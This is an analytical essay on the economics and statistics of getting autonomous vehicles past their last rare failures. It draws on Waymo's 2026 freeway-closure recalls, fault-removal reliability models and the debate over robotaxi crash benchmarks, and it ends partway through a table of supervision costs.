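# The Economics of Last-Mile Reliability in Autonomous Systems

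## What the last failures are and who pays for them

Autonomous systems, whether they drive cars or write software, tend to handle ordinary cases well long before they handle rare ones. Last-mile reliability is the final reduction in failures that lets a system that usually works run without constant supervision. Achieving it is as much an economic problem as an engineering one, because the rare failures cost money for as long as they persist. Either a company pays someone to watch for them, or whoever is nearby when one happens bears the cost. Most of the public data comes from robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver on board, partly because the law requires their operators to report crashes and recalls.

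Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American robotaxi market, had trouble with closed freeway lanes throughout 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes the spring events. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure. Waymo found that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

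The failure came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported at least eight similar entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more within days of another software update. Those three were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then recalled its whole driverless fleet, 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody had reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane events, and Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

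These entries are rare by everyday standards. Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At that pace, it drove about 24 million miles in the six weeks before the ban, with one known closed-lane entry for every two million. An average car, at some 1,300 miles a week, would go about thirty years between entries. The estimate is rough because the fleet has grown since February, which lowers the rate, and only part of its driving takes place on freeways, which raises the rate there. Even so, after the ban Waymo halted freeway rides in every market, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*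 (2026).

Besides Waymo, five companies matter for the public evidence. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law-review article on the industry, cover all of them:

- Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that the car's owner must supervise, and in 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin with employees on board as monitors.
- Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in Las Vegas in a vehicle of its own design.
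- Pony.ai is a Chinese firm that specialises in automated driving.
- Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs one of China's robotaxi services.
- Cruise, the robotaxi company General Motors bought, suspended its American service after a 2023 incident, and General Motors wound it up a year later.

### The vocabulary of failure

A failure rate, written λ, is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per mile or per task. Multiplying a per-mile λ by the miles driven gives the expected number of failures. The rate is meaningful only if we know which kind of failure it counts. Engineers describe improvement in nines, where each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 99% to 99.9%.

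Closed lanes belong to a long tail, a very large number of rare situations that together make up a substantial share of failures. Suppose a thousand situations each turn up once in ten million miles. A car will meet one of them every ten thousand miles on average, and fixing any single one removes a thousandth of the problem. Waymo's other recalls show the variety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* followed an event in April 2026, when an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch on a 40-mph road. Another recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reported that the car had followed the officer's directions before something briefly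 hid the officer from view.

The operating domain, which engineers call the "operational design domain", is the set of places, roads, weather and tasks in which the developer intends the system to work unaided. The developer can change it from one week to the next, for example by removing freeways in Phoenix.

A safety margin is the distance between how a company runs a system and the point where harm becomes likely. Waymo's cars hit nobody in the closed lanes, but they drove at speed where the DMV said construction workers and equipment were present. This reduced the safety margin in a way that crash statistics don't measure.

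### Requests for help, blocked roads and crashes

People who argue about robotaxi reliability often have different events in mind. Requests for help, stops that block traffic and crashes differ in frequency by factors of thousands, and different people pay for each.

When the driving software meets something it cannot resolve, it sends a request for help to a person elsewhere. At Waymo, this person is a remote assistance agent, who gives advice that the software can use or reject but does not drive the car or watch it continuously. Aurora uses a similar system for its driverless trucks. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, told the US Senate that an unusual road closure is the sort of case in which a truck needs human judgment. A closed lane can therefore lead to a routine request, provided the software recognises that something is odd.

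Requests for remote help can be very common. Cruise's cars needed help every four to five miles in late 2023, according to press reports that Walker Smith and Wansley cite. Each request takes some of a remote worker's time and perhaps delays the passenger. More recent rates are hard to find. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for theirs in February 2026. Aurora answered only that the frequency "varies", and May Mobility, another operator of driverless vehicles, replied that such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Senator Markey's office (2026) described the result as a "stunning lack of transparency". May Mobility has a point about comparability, since each company decides for itself what triggers a request, but that is a reason to publish the definition along with the number.

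A vehicle may stop and block traffic when help does not arrive or does not work. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull safely off the freeway if no one answers, but a narrow city street may have nowhere to pull over, and a car that stops there to protect its passenger can hold up everyone behind it. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarised a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses, but gave no rate for these disruptions, and no operator seems to publish one. The operator pays for a crew to retrieve the vehicle. Other drivers lose time, as does a patient waiting for an ambulance, and Waymo is not charged for those delays.

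Crashes are the best documented of these events. An early study by Chen and Shladover, which Walker Smith and Wansley cite, found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 15.5 for Uber trips there. The comparison probably makes human drivers look safer than they are, because the law required companies to report robotaxi crashes, while many crashes between ordinary cars go unreported. Waymo's own later comparison, reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), is much more favourable to the company, but it counts only serious crashes. The operator's losses include the cost of repairs, insurance and investigation, and possibly its permit to operate, while the injured person bears the remaining losses.

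The kind of failure has to be specified first because the rates differ widely, and a company could cut its help requests tenfold without changing its crash rate. Crashes, at one every 71,000 miles, are a little over four nines rarer than help requests, at one every 4.5 miles or so. Fatal collisions among American drivers generally, at 1.33 per 100 million miles, are another three nines rarer. These figures come from different companies and, in the last case, from human drivers, so the gaps are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

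The closed-lane entries fit none of the three descriptions. The cars kept moving and hit nothing. These entries also show a limit of remote assistance as Waymo describes it, because an agent who waits for requests cannot catch an error that the software has not detected. Waymo's June remedy included slowing the car when it may be in a construction zone and giving remote agents more scope to help it there. In effect, the company tried to turn an undetected failure into an ordinary request for help, which is far cheaper.

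### Four layers of cost

Walker Smith and Wansley divide the costs of a robotaxi service into four layers, according to what makes them grow. The first is development, the fixed cost of building a safe, working driving system. The major companies have each spent billions on it over a decade, and the spending continues after the system matures because roads and road users keep changing. The second is the cost of each new market, where the company must map the territory, secure enough remote assistance capacity and find depots for storing, charging and cleaning the cars. The third is the cost of each vehicle, including its sensors and computers. Waymo's co-chief executive has said that the equipment can cost as much as $100,000 per car, while Baidu has said it builds an entire robotaxi for less than $30,000. The fourth is the cost of each mile, which covers remote labour, electricity, cleaning,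 maintenance and, indirectly, insurance.

Rare failures add costs in all four layers (development, vehicle, market and mile). Mapping is mainly a market cost, though maps also need updating whenever roadwork changes the road. Remote supervision is partly a market cost, because a company needs enough staff ready before its first ride in a city, and partly a per-mile cost, because it then pays for their time as the cars drive. A safety driver, where there is one, is an especially high per-mile cost. Walker Smith and Wansley do not give redundancy (backup sensors, computers or brakes) its own layer. The hardware fits naturally under vehicle costs, and the work of making the backups function together fits under development.

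How a cost changes as a fleet grows depends on its layer. A software repair is a development cost, and every car gets it, so its cost per mile falls as the miles add up. A remote worker's hour covers only so many miles. Companies therefore have a strong reason to move failures from the mile layer to the development layer, even when the repair is expensive. Shared software also spreads mistakes. Walker Smith and Wansley remark that in a sense every robotaxi a company deploys has the same driver, and when that driver misjudges cones, seven cars can make the mistake on one day.

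Fixing one kind of failure can add costs in several layers at once, as Waymo's June repair did. The company rewrote software (a development cost), changed its procedures for spotting construction planned by road authorities (largely local knowledge, and so a market cost) and widened the role of remote agents (a cost per mile). It also lost revenue from freeway rides in the meantime, which doesn't appear in any of the layers because it isn't an expense.

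Waymo's cars in San Francisco drove more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, according to data that Walker Smith and Wansley cite. Revenue from each paid mile therefore has to cover the running costs of about 1.7 miles.

### Why the value comes in a step

Halving a self-driving car's failure rate usually does little to reduce labour costs. Suppose a car needs a person on 1% of its trips, for failures that somebody must catch within seconds. Because the company cannot predict which trips those are, it puts a watcher in the car on nearly all of them. If a watcher costs $15 a trip, the average cost is about $15. If the company could predict the bad trips, it could staff only those, and the average would fall to 15 cents.

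Let w be the watcher's cost per trip, p the share of trips with a failure, and c the average cost of a failure when nobody is on board to catch it. If the watcher reliably catches failures, a watched trip costs w regardless of p. An unwatched trip costs p × c on average. Removing the watcher saves money once p × c is less than w, or equivalently once p is below w/c. The table uses invented round numbers, $15 for w and $30,000 for c.

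| Trips with a failure | Cost per trip with nobody on board | Cheaper choice | Saving per trip against a watched car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000 | Watcher | $0 |
| 1% | $300 | Watcher | $0 |
| 0.1% | $30 | Watcher | $0 |
| 0.01% | $3 | Nobody on board | $12 |
| 0.001% | $0.30 | Nobody on board | $14.70 |

Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% adds two nines of reliability but saves nothing in wages. Cutting it to 0.01% saves $12 a trip, and cutting it again to 0.001% saves less than $3 more. Nearly all the value comes from crossing the threshold, which in this case is one failure in 2,000 trips.

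The threshold depends on c, which varies with the kind of failure. If the car can stop safely and wait for a remote agent, c might be a few dollars, and the watcher can leave even when failures are frequent. That is how Cruise could run driverless cars that needed help every few miles. If the car enters a construction zone without detecting it, c is far larger. Handling failures safely can therefore help a company as much as reducing how often they happen.

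The value of c also depends on whose costs are counted. The company will weigh the costs it expects to pay, which may not include those of a blocked ambulance. If it ignores such costs, it will find it worthwhile to remove the watcher earlier than the public would want.

A company can partly get around the step by restricting the operating domain, using a rough prediction of where failures will happen. If failures concentrate on freeways, the company can keep the car off freeways and run it unsupervised elsewhere. Keeping cars off freeways was the interim remedy in June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The method works only for failures that can be predicted from location, weather or time of day, and the company loses the revenue from the excluded trips. It also doesn't help with new kinds of situations. The Star's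 *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle" as the service spreads to more cities.

In New York, Uber and Lyft drivers receive about 75 to 80% of the base fare. Removing the driver saves less than that, because the robotaxi company takes over the cost of the car, its cleaning, its maintenance and some of the insurance. It also still needs some workers. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for its 3,000 cars in February 2026, while Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per vehicle in late 2023, more than the one driver a taxi has at any moment. Walker Smith and Wansley call the labour saving "hypothetical" for now.

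Tesla's main product avoids the problem because the car's owner supervises it without pay, so Tesla can earn money at failure rates where a robotaxi company would be paying for a watcher on every trip. Whether a company can progress from there to driverless operation is in dispute. Waymo has called the attempt to grow driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took to be aimed at Tesla. Waymo is a competitor, and its remark doesn't settle the dispute. But the phrase describes the upper rows of the table fairly well, because each nine there is real progress but leaves the watcher's wage unchanged.

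## Why each further cut in failures costs more to make and to prove

To remove the safety driver from its cars, a company has to reduce failures below a threshold and verify that it has done so. Both get harder as failures get rarer. Engineers discover many rare faults only when they cause trouble, and rarer faults take longer to appear.

### How repairs bring a failure rate down

In this model, a driving system has many separate faults. A fault is a defect, such as a tendency to misread cones at a ramp, and a failure is any wrong manoeuvre it causes that somebody would have had to correct. Fault i causes λi failures per mile, and engineers repair it after its first failure.

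A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per mile has probability exp(−λn) of causing none in n miles, where exp(−x) means e to the power −x and e is about 2.718. If it has caused a failure, engineers have removed it and it contributes nothing to the future failure rate. Otherwise it is still in the system and contributes λ. Its expected contribution after n miles is therefore λ·exp(−λn), and the expected failure rate of the whole system is the sum of λi·exp(−λi·n) over all the faults.

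After n miles, a fault with a high failure rate has almost certainly shown up, and one with a very low rate seldom causes a failure. A fault with rate λ per mile has an expected contribution of λ·exp(−λn) failures per mile. The derivative with respect to λ is exp(−λn)·(1 − λn), which is zero when λ = 1/n, so the contribution is at most 1/(e·n), or about 0.37/n. After a million miles, no single fault can add more than one expected failure per 2.7 million miles, and N faults together cannot add more than N/(e·n).

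*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives the bound for software in general. The bound requires an estimate of the number of faults, but not of their individual failure rates. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) sets out its strong assumptions: the conditions of use stay the same, repairing one fault leaves the others unchanged, no two faults cause the same failure, and engineers find and correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. The bound is also an average. A fault with the worst-case rate has a 37% chance of going undetected in the test, in which case it still fails at the full rate of 1/n.

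Two systems can start with the same failure rate and respond very differently to repairs. Suppose one has 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 10,000 miles, and the other has a million faults that each cause a failure once every 100 million miles. Both start at one failure per 100 miles.

| Miles driven | 100 faults, each once per 10,000 miles | A million faults, each once per 100 million miles |
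|---|---|---|
| 0 | One failure per 100 miles | One failure per 100 miles |
| 10,000 | One per 272 miles | One per 100 miles |
| 100,000 | One per 2.2 million miles | One per 100 miles |
| 1 million | Practically none | One per 101 miles |
| 100 million | Practically none | One per 272 miles |
| 1 billion | Practically none | One per 2.2 million miles |

After a million miles, the system with 100 faults is almost free of them, and its engineers have made 100 repairs. Engineers on the system with a million faults have made about 9,950 repairs, one for each failure, and its failure rate is still 99% of the original. If each repair cost $10,000, an invented figure, the first company would have spent $1 million to remove nearly all its faults, and the second would have spent nearly $100 million to cut its failure rate by 1%. A company cannot tell from its early failure rate which kind of system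 it has, so it has to make repairs and see whether the rate falls.

### What real fault rates look like

Real software has a mixture of common and rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, tracked the testing of a command and control system in which engineers attempted a fix after every failure. After the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the average time to the next failure, estimated with a statistical model, was 289 units. After the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimated average had risen to 1,054. Total testing time had grown almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini found this pattern consistently in their work. Their explanation, which matches the formula, is that the faults that cause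 failures most often are found first, so each later repair removes a smaller share of the failures.

The bound gives a minimum number of remaining faults, which the table alone does not. At the 130th failure, the total testing time was 70 times the average wait for another failure. If the bound's assumptions held, N/e had to be at least 70, so the program must have started with at least 190 faults. Engineers had seen 130 failures, so at least 60 faults remained, and on average these caused failures less often than the faults already removed.

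The classic evidence of how rarely a software fault can cause errors is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of IBM software failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in the large systems studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would never see such a fault, but a manufacturer with 5,000 machines in use would see each one about once a year. Adams wanted to know when users should install preventive fixes, and he found that most of the benefit came from removing a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent errors, which users met early in the software's life.

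Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, report that Adams's failure rates fit a log-normal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. In seven releases of IBM and Stratus operating systems, the standard deviation of those logarithms ranged from about 2.6 to 3.5. If it is 3, a fault one standard deviation above the middle causes failures about 400 times as often as a fault the same distance below it.

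They explain the shape by arguing that a fault deep inside a program shows only when a chain of conditions holds at once. The probabilities along the chain multiply, and products of many varying numbers tend towards a log-normal distribution. They checked this on a 10,000-line program written for the European Space Agency, with 28 known faults, and the predicted spread of failure rates came close to the observed one. Knowing the spread also tightens the bound, to roughly a third of its worst-case value when the standard deviation is 3. But the tighter bound still falls only in inverse proportion to the miles driven.

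Road situations multiply in much the same way, although nobody has published a comparable measurement for a driving system. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many hard cases contain only familiar objects. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. When the sign's pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on, but when a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

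Koopman compares training data to a sample of a million lottery tickets, which probably won't include a big winner even though big winners exist. The rare situations behind severe crashes are missing from the data in the same way. He thinks developers have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many of these situations to catch them all. He says catching enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable is "easily a decade away", if it can happen at all. That date is his judgment, based on robotaxi incidents and long experience in the field. The million-fault column shows why he could be right about the difficulty even if developers repair everything they find.

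### Does every nine cost the same?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He recalled a perfect drive in a Waymo demonstration in about 2014, and estimated that his own team had got through two or three nines in five years. He did not say which failures he was counting, or whether he measured work in money, engineers or time.

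The choice of measure turns out to matter a great deal. The fault model gives different answers for repairs and for miles, depending on how the fault rates are spread:

- If every fault has the same rate, each nine takes the same number of extra miles and a tenth as many repairs as the nine before. In the example with 100 faults, 23,000 miles and 90 repairs bring one nine, and another 23,000 miles and 9 repairs bring the next.
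- If the faults are spread evenly over the scale, with as many that fail once in 10,000 miles as once in 100,000 or once in a million, the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/n. Each nine then takes the same number of repairs but ten times as many miles in total.
- If rarer faults are also more numerous, repairs and miles both multiply with each nine. The command and control system behaved like this. Carrying its trend forward, another nine would take about 80 times the testing and eight times as many repairs.

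Karpathy's rule fits an even spread of faults if the work is mostly repairs, but fails if it is mostly driving far enough to find the faults. The data for the command and control system cover less than a fourfold improvement, so extending its trend to a whole nine, which is a tenfold improvement, is a stretch. If fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, the rule could also change along the way, because rarer faults are more numerous until testing reaches the middle of the bell curve and less numerous after that.

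Engineers' rules of thumb also conflict. The Technium's *The March of Nines* reports both the equal-work rule, in which each nine takes as much work as the last, and a harsher one, in which each takes ten times the time and money of the last. The essay uses the equal-work rule to guess that Waymo, which has spent about $25 billion, will need another decade and another $25 billion to reach full autonomy. That would follow only if Waymo has as many nines left to gain as it has already gained, and the essay gives neither number.

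Long extrapolations from such curves deserve suspicion. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) assumes that a self-driving system's death rate falls as a power of the miles driven. With an exponent of 0.5, its illustrative figures require four trillion miles, more than Americans drive in a year, to reach one death per 100 million miles. With an exponent of 0.3, they require about 10²¹ miles. The starting values were only examples, but a small change in the exponent makes a very hard target physically impossible to reach. Even with an exponent of 0.5, the curve implies one death every 560,000 miles after 127 million miles, whereas Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by that distance.

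Even if Karpathy is right and each nine costs the same, say $1 billion, the cost per failure avoided rises tenfold with every nine. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, and fails once every 10,000 miles would have 20,000 failures a year. The first nine prevents 18,000 of them, at about $56,000 for each failure avoided in a year of driving. The next prevents 1,800, at $556,000 each, and the one after that prevents 180, at $5.6 million each.

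A growing fleet offsets the rising cost of avoiding each failure. If a company's fleet drives ten times as far by the time it reaches each new nine of reliability, the cost per failure avoided stays level, which favours companies with large fleets. How far it pays a company to cut failures depends on how much those failures cost.

### What could make the curve kinder or harsher

Simulation is the most obvious way to reduce the cost, because it adds miles without cars, drivers or passengers. Engineers can also run a rare situation thousands of times, with small variations, instead of waiting for it to occur. In the fault model, this raises n at low cost, but only for faults that the simulated world can trigger. For example, if a fault appears only on flooded roads with a 40-mph limit and nobody has thought to simulate one, a billion simulated miles will not reveal it.

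Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that two decades of cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now whether the simulated conditions are right and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure can be trusted.

Learned systems may also generalise, so that one repair removes a whole family of faults. If the million rare faults above fall into groups of 100, and fixing any member of a group fixes the other 99, then a fault from each group appears once per million miles. After a million miles, 37% of the original failure rate remains instead of 99%, and the engineers have made about 6,300 repairs instead of 9,950. Generalising over 100 faults at a time reduces the failure rate as much as driving 100 times as far.

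People disagree about whether current models generalise that well. Patel put the optimistic case to Karpathy that much of self-driving's long history went into basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have. On this view, a car can understand somebody waving it down the road without special training. Karpathy agreed that newer models are more general but said they are still fallible and have many gaps. Koopman's stop-sign cases suggest where some of those gaps may lie, because two nearly identical scenes can differ in the detail that determines the right response.

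Repairs sometimes don't work, which reduces these savings. If a fault has to cause d failures before engineers remove it, the bound becomes d·N/(e·n), according to Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 paper, so a company that needs ten attempts per fault must drive ten times as far for the same assurance. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, where a single trained network handles everything from sensor input to driving decisions, so engineers have no particular line of code to correct and must find training data that changes the behaviour. Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes again after the company's June update, which fits the same pattern, whatever the technical reason.

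A repair can also add faults, which then need repairs of their own. If each repair introduces r new faults on average, fixing N original faults takes N/(1 − r) repairs. The total rises by 25% if one repair in five adds a fault, and the repairs never end if every one does. This formula treats all faults as equal, so it can understate the harm when a new fault is far worse than the one it replaced. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the possible damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and they see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the system for a long time afterwards.

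Driving conditions change too. Cities redesign junctions, builders put up new kinds of barrier and the company opens in new places. If these changes create new faults at a steady pace, the failure rate stops falling once engineers repair faults as fast as new ones appear. Each fault causes one failure before its repair, so the long-run failure rate equals the rate at which new faults appear. A fleet that drives 17 million miles a month and acquires 50 new faults in that time would settle at one failure per 340,000 miles. The company could get below that rate only by finding faults before they cause failures on the road, or by building a system that has fewer faults to begin with.

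### Proving that a failure is rare

A company that has fixed nearly everything still has to prove it. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a given type of event, such as a death. If the true rate is λ events per mile, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λn). That chance is 5% when λn is ln 20, or about 3. A true rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three.

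American drivers cover about 80 million miles for every road death, according to *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Under the rule of three, a robotaxi fleet would need 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and 2.4 billion to show that it is ten times better. A single death raises the 240 million to about 380 million, and a second to about 500 million.

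Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate than large ones. If a fleet had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would need about 11.5 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving any advantage at the 95% confidence level. At four million miles a week, that would take 55 years. In a 2016 passage that Zipper quotes, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, similarly concluded that proving safety would take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles".

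Littlewood and Strigini had made the general argument in 1993 with civil aircraft in mind, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a period without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is about 114,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 114 years for a fleet of 1,000.

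The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that it leaves about a one-in-ten chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Testing cannot confirm that a system meets it, so the confidence must come from elsewhere, such as the record of similar designs or mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. In one of their examples, the goal is an even chance of a million hours without failure, but testers have time for only a thousand. The evaluator must believe the system meets the goal before the test begins, because the test adds almost nothing to that confidence.

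Developers also use the same miles to find faults and to prove their absence, and these goals conflict. A failure on the road helps engineers find a fault, but it ends the failure-free record and leads to a repair. Strictly speaking, the repaired system is not the one that drove the earlier miles.

### Waymo's crash record and the dispute over it

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, the largest public record of its kind. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the last column are calculated from the rates and mileage Waymo reports.

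| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Human drivers would have had more than 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had 841 fewer, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes, while the benchmark for human drivers is about 58. The uncertainty is wide with so few crashes, but Waymo is still at least 85% below the benchmark. Measured in nines, Waymo is about three-quarters of a nine better than human drivers on injuries and 1.3 nines better on serious injuries.

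The gains vary by type of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. In some of them the other driver will have run into the Waymo, and Waymo can do only so much to prevent that by changing its software.

Most of the dispute concerns the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury-crash figure upward for the 32% of such crashes that are not reported to police. These choices matter because the benchmark varies more between cities than Waymo's own rate does. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human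 rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, though its cars drive fairly similarly in both. But the benchmark would have to overstate human injury crashes more than fivefold to eliminate Waymo's overall advantage.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an analysis by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the general picture. The institute examined driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, removing duplicates and counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.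 The institute relied on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Several of Zipper's interviewees remain unpersuaded. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less, and that it controls which information it releases. His point about streets weakens comparisons with national averages more than comparisons with Waymo's local benchmark. Koopman notes that when robotaxis drive without a passenger, fewer people are on board to get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. That is good evidence about how often its cars crash, but weaker evidence about how many people the crashes hurt.

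By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing the miles by the deaths gives Waymo a rate of one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the national average of one per 80 million.

Waymo's explanation of its method reveals a flaw in the comparison. A crash usually involves more than one vehicle. National deaths per mile spread each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road, while Raifman's calculation counts it against Waymo's miles alone. If fatal crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, as police-reported crashes in general do, an ordinary car is in a fatal crash about once in 44 million miles, and Waymo looks better than average. With only two events, neither version is strong evidence.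 The 95% range runs from about one fatal crash per 525 million miles to one per 18 million, so Waymo could be much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough to test for a change in deaths alone, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. Fatal and serious crashes probably have similar causes, so the 95% reduction is some evidence about deaths too. This assumption could be wrong if robotaxis make unusual mistakes that are rare but deadly.

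Waymo also cites simulations in which its software replaced each driver in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations cover only crashes that people caused, so they cannot include types of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would have. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles, which Waymo would reach in a little over eight years at its early-2026 pace, and sooner as the fleet grows.

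A longer record does not remove another objection. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so old miles may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, that its recent miles outweigh the older ones, and that splitting the record weakens the statistics. It tests each new release separately before using it.

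If the mileage count restarted with each major release, a company could still publish an injury rate for each one within weeks of collecting the reports. In two weeks at four million miles a week, human drivers would have about 30 injury crashes and Waymo about five, which is enough to tell them apart. Over the same two weeks, the expected number of deaths at the human rate would be only a tenth of one, and no release stays in service long enough to show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

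The published totals offer a partial check on Reimer's worry. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction at 220 million. If the injury-crash rate over the next 51 million miles had been half that of human drivers, the combined reduction would have dropped to about 76%, so recent versions cannot have been much worse on injuries. This check would miss a release that performed badly for only a week, and it excludes freeway failures because the totals cover only surface streets.

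For rare and severe events, Waymo has to argue from the quality of its release process. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such an argument can support. If all success rates are treated as equally likely at first, the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Fifty good releases in a row would still leave about a 2% chance that the next one falls short. Any further confidence has to come from the tests Waymo runs before each release, and Waymo decides how much of that evidence to publish.

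## Human supervision and its cost per mile

While a company is still removing faults and gathering evidence, people have to cover the failures that remain. The cost depends mainly on the supervision ratio, the number of vehicles that one person on duty covers. If that person costs W dollars an hour and covers k cars that each average v miles an hour, supervision costs W/(k × v) per mile. If we assume for illustration that W is $30 and v is 15 mph, one person per car costs $2 a mile, and one person for ten cars costs 20 cents a mile.

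| Arrangement | Who detects a failure | How soon a person can act | Labour cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or monitor in the car | The person, watching the road | A second or two, if attentive | $2.00 |
| One remote watcher per car | The person, watching video | The same, plus the delay on the link | $2.00 |
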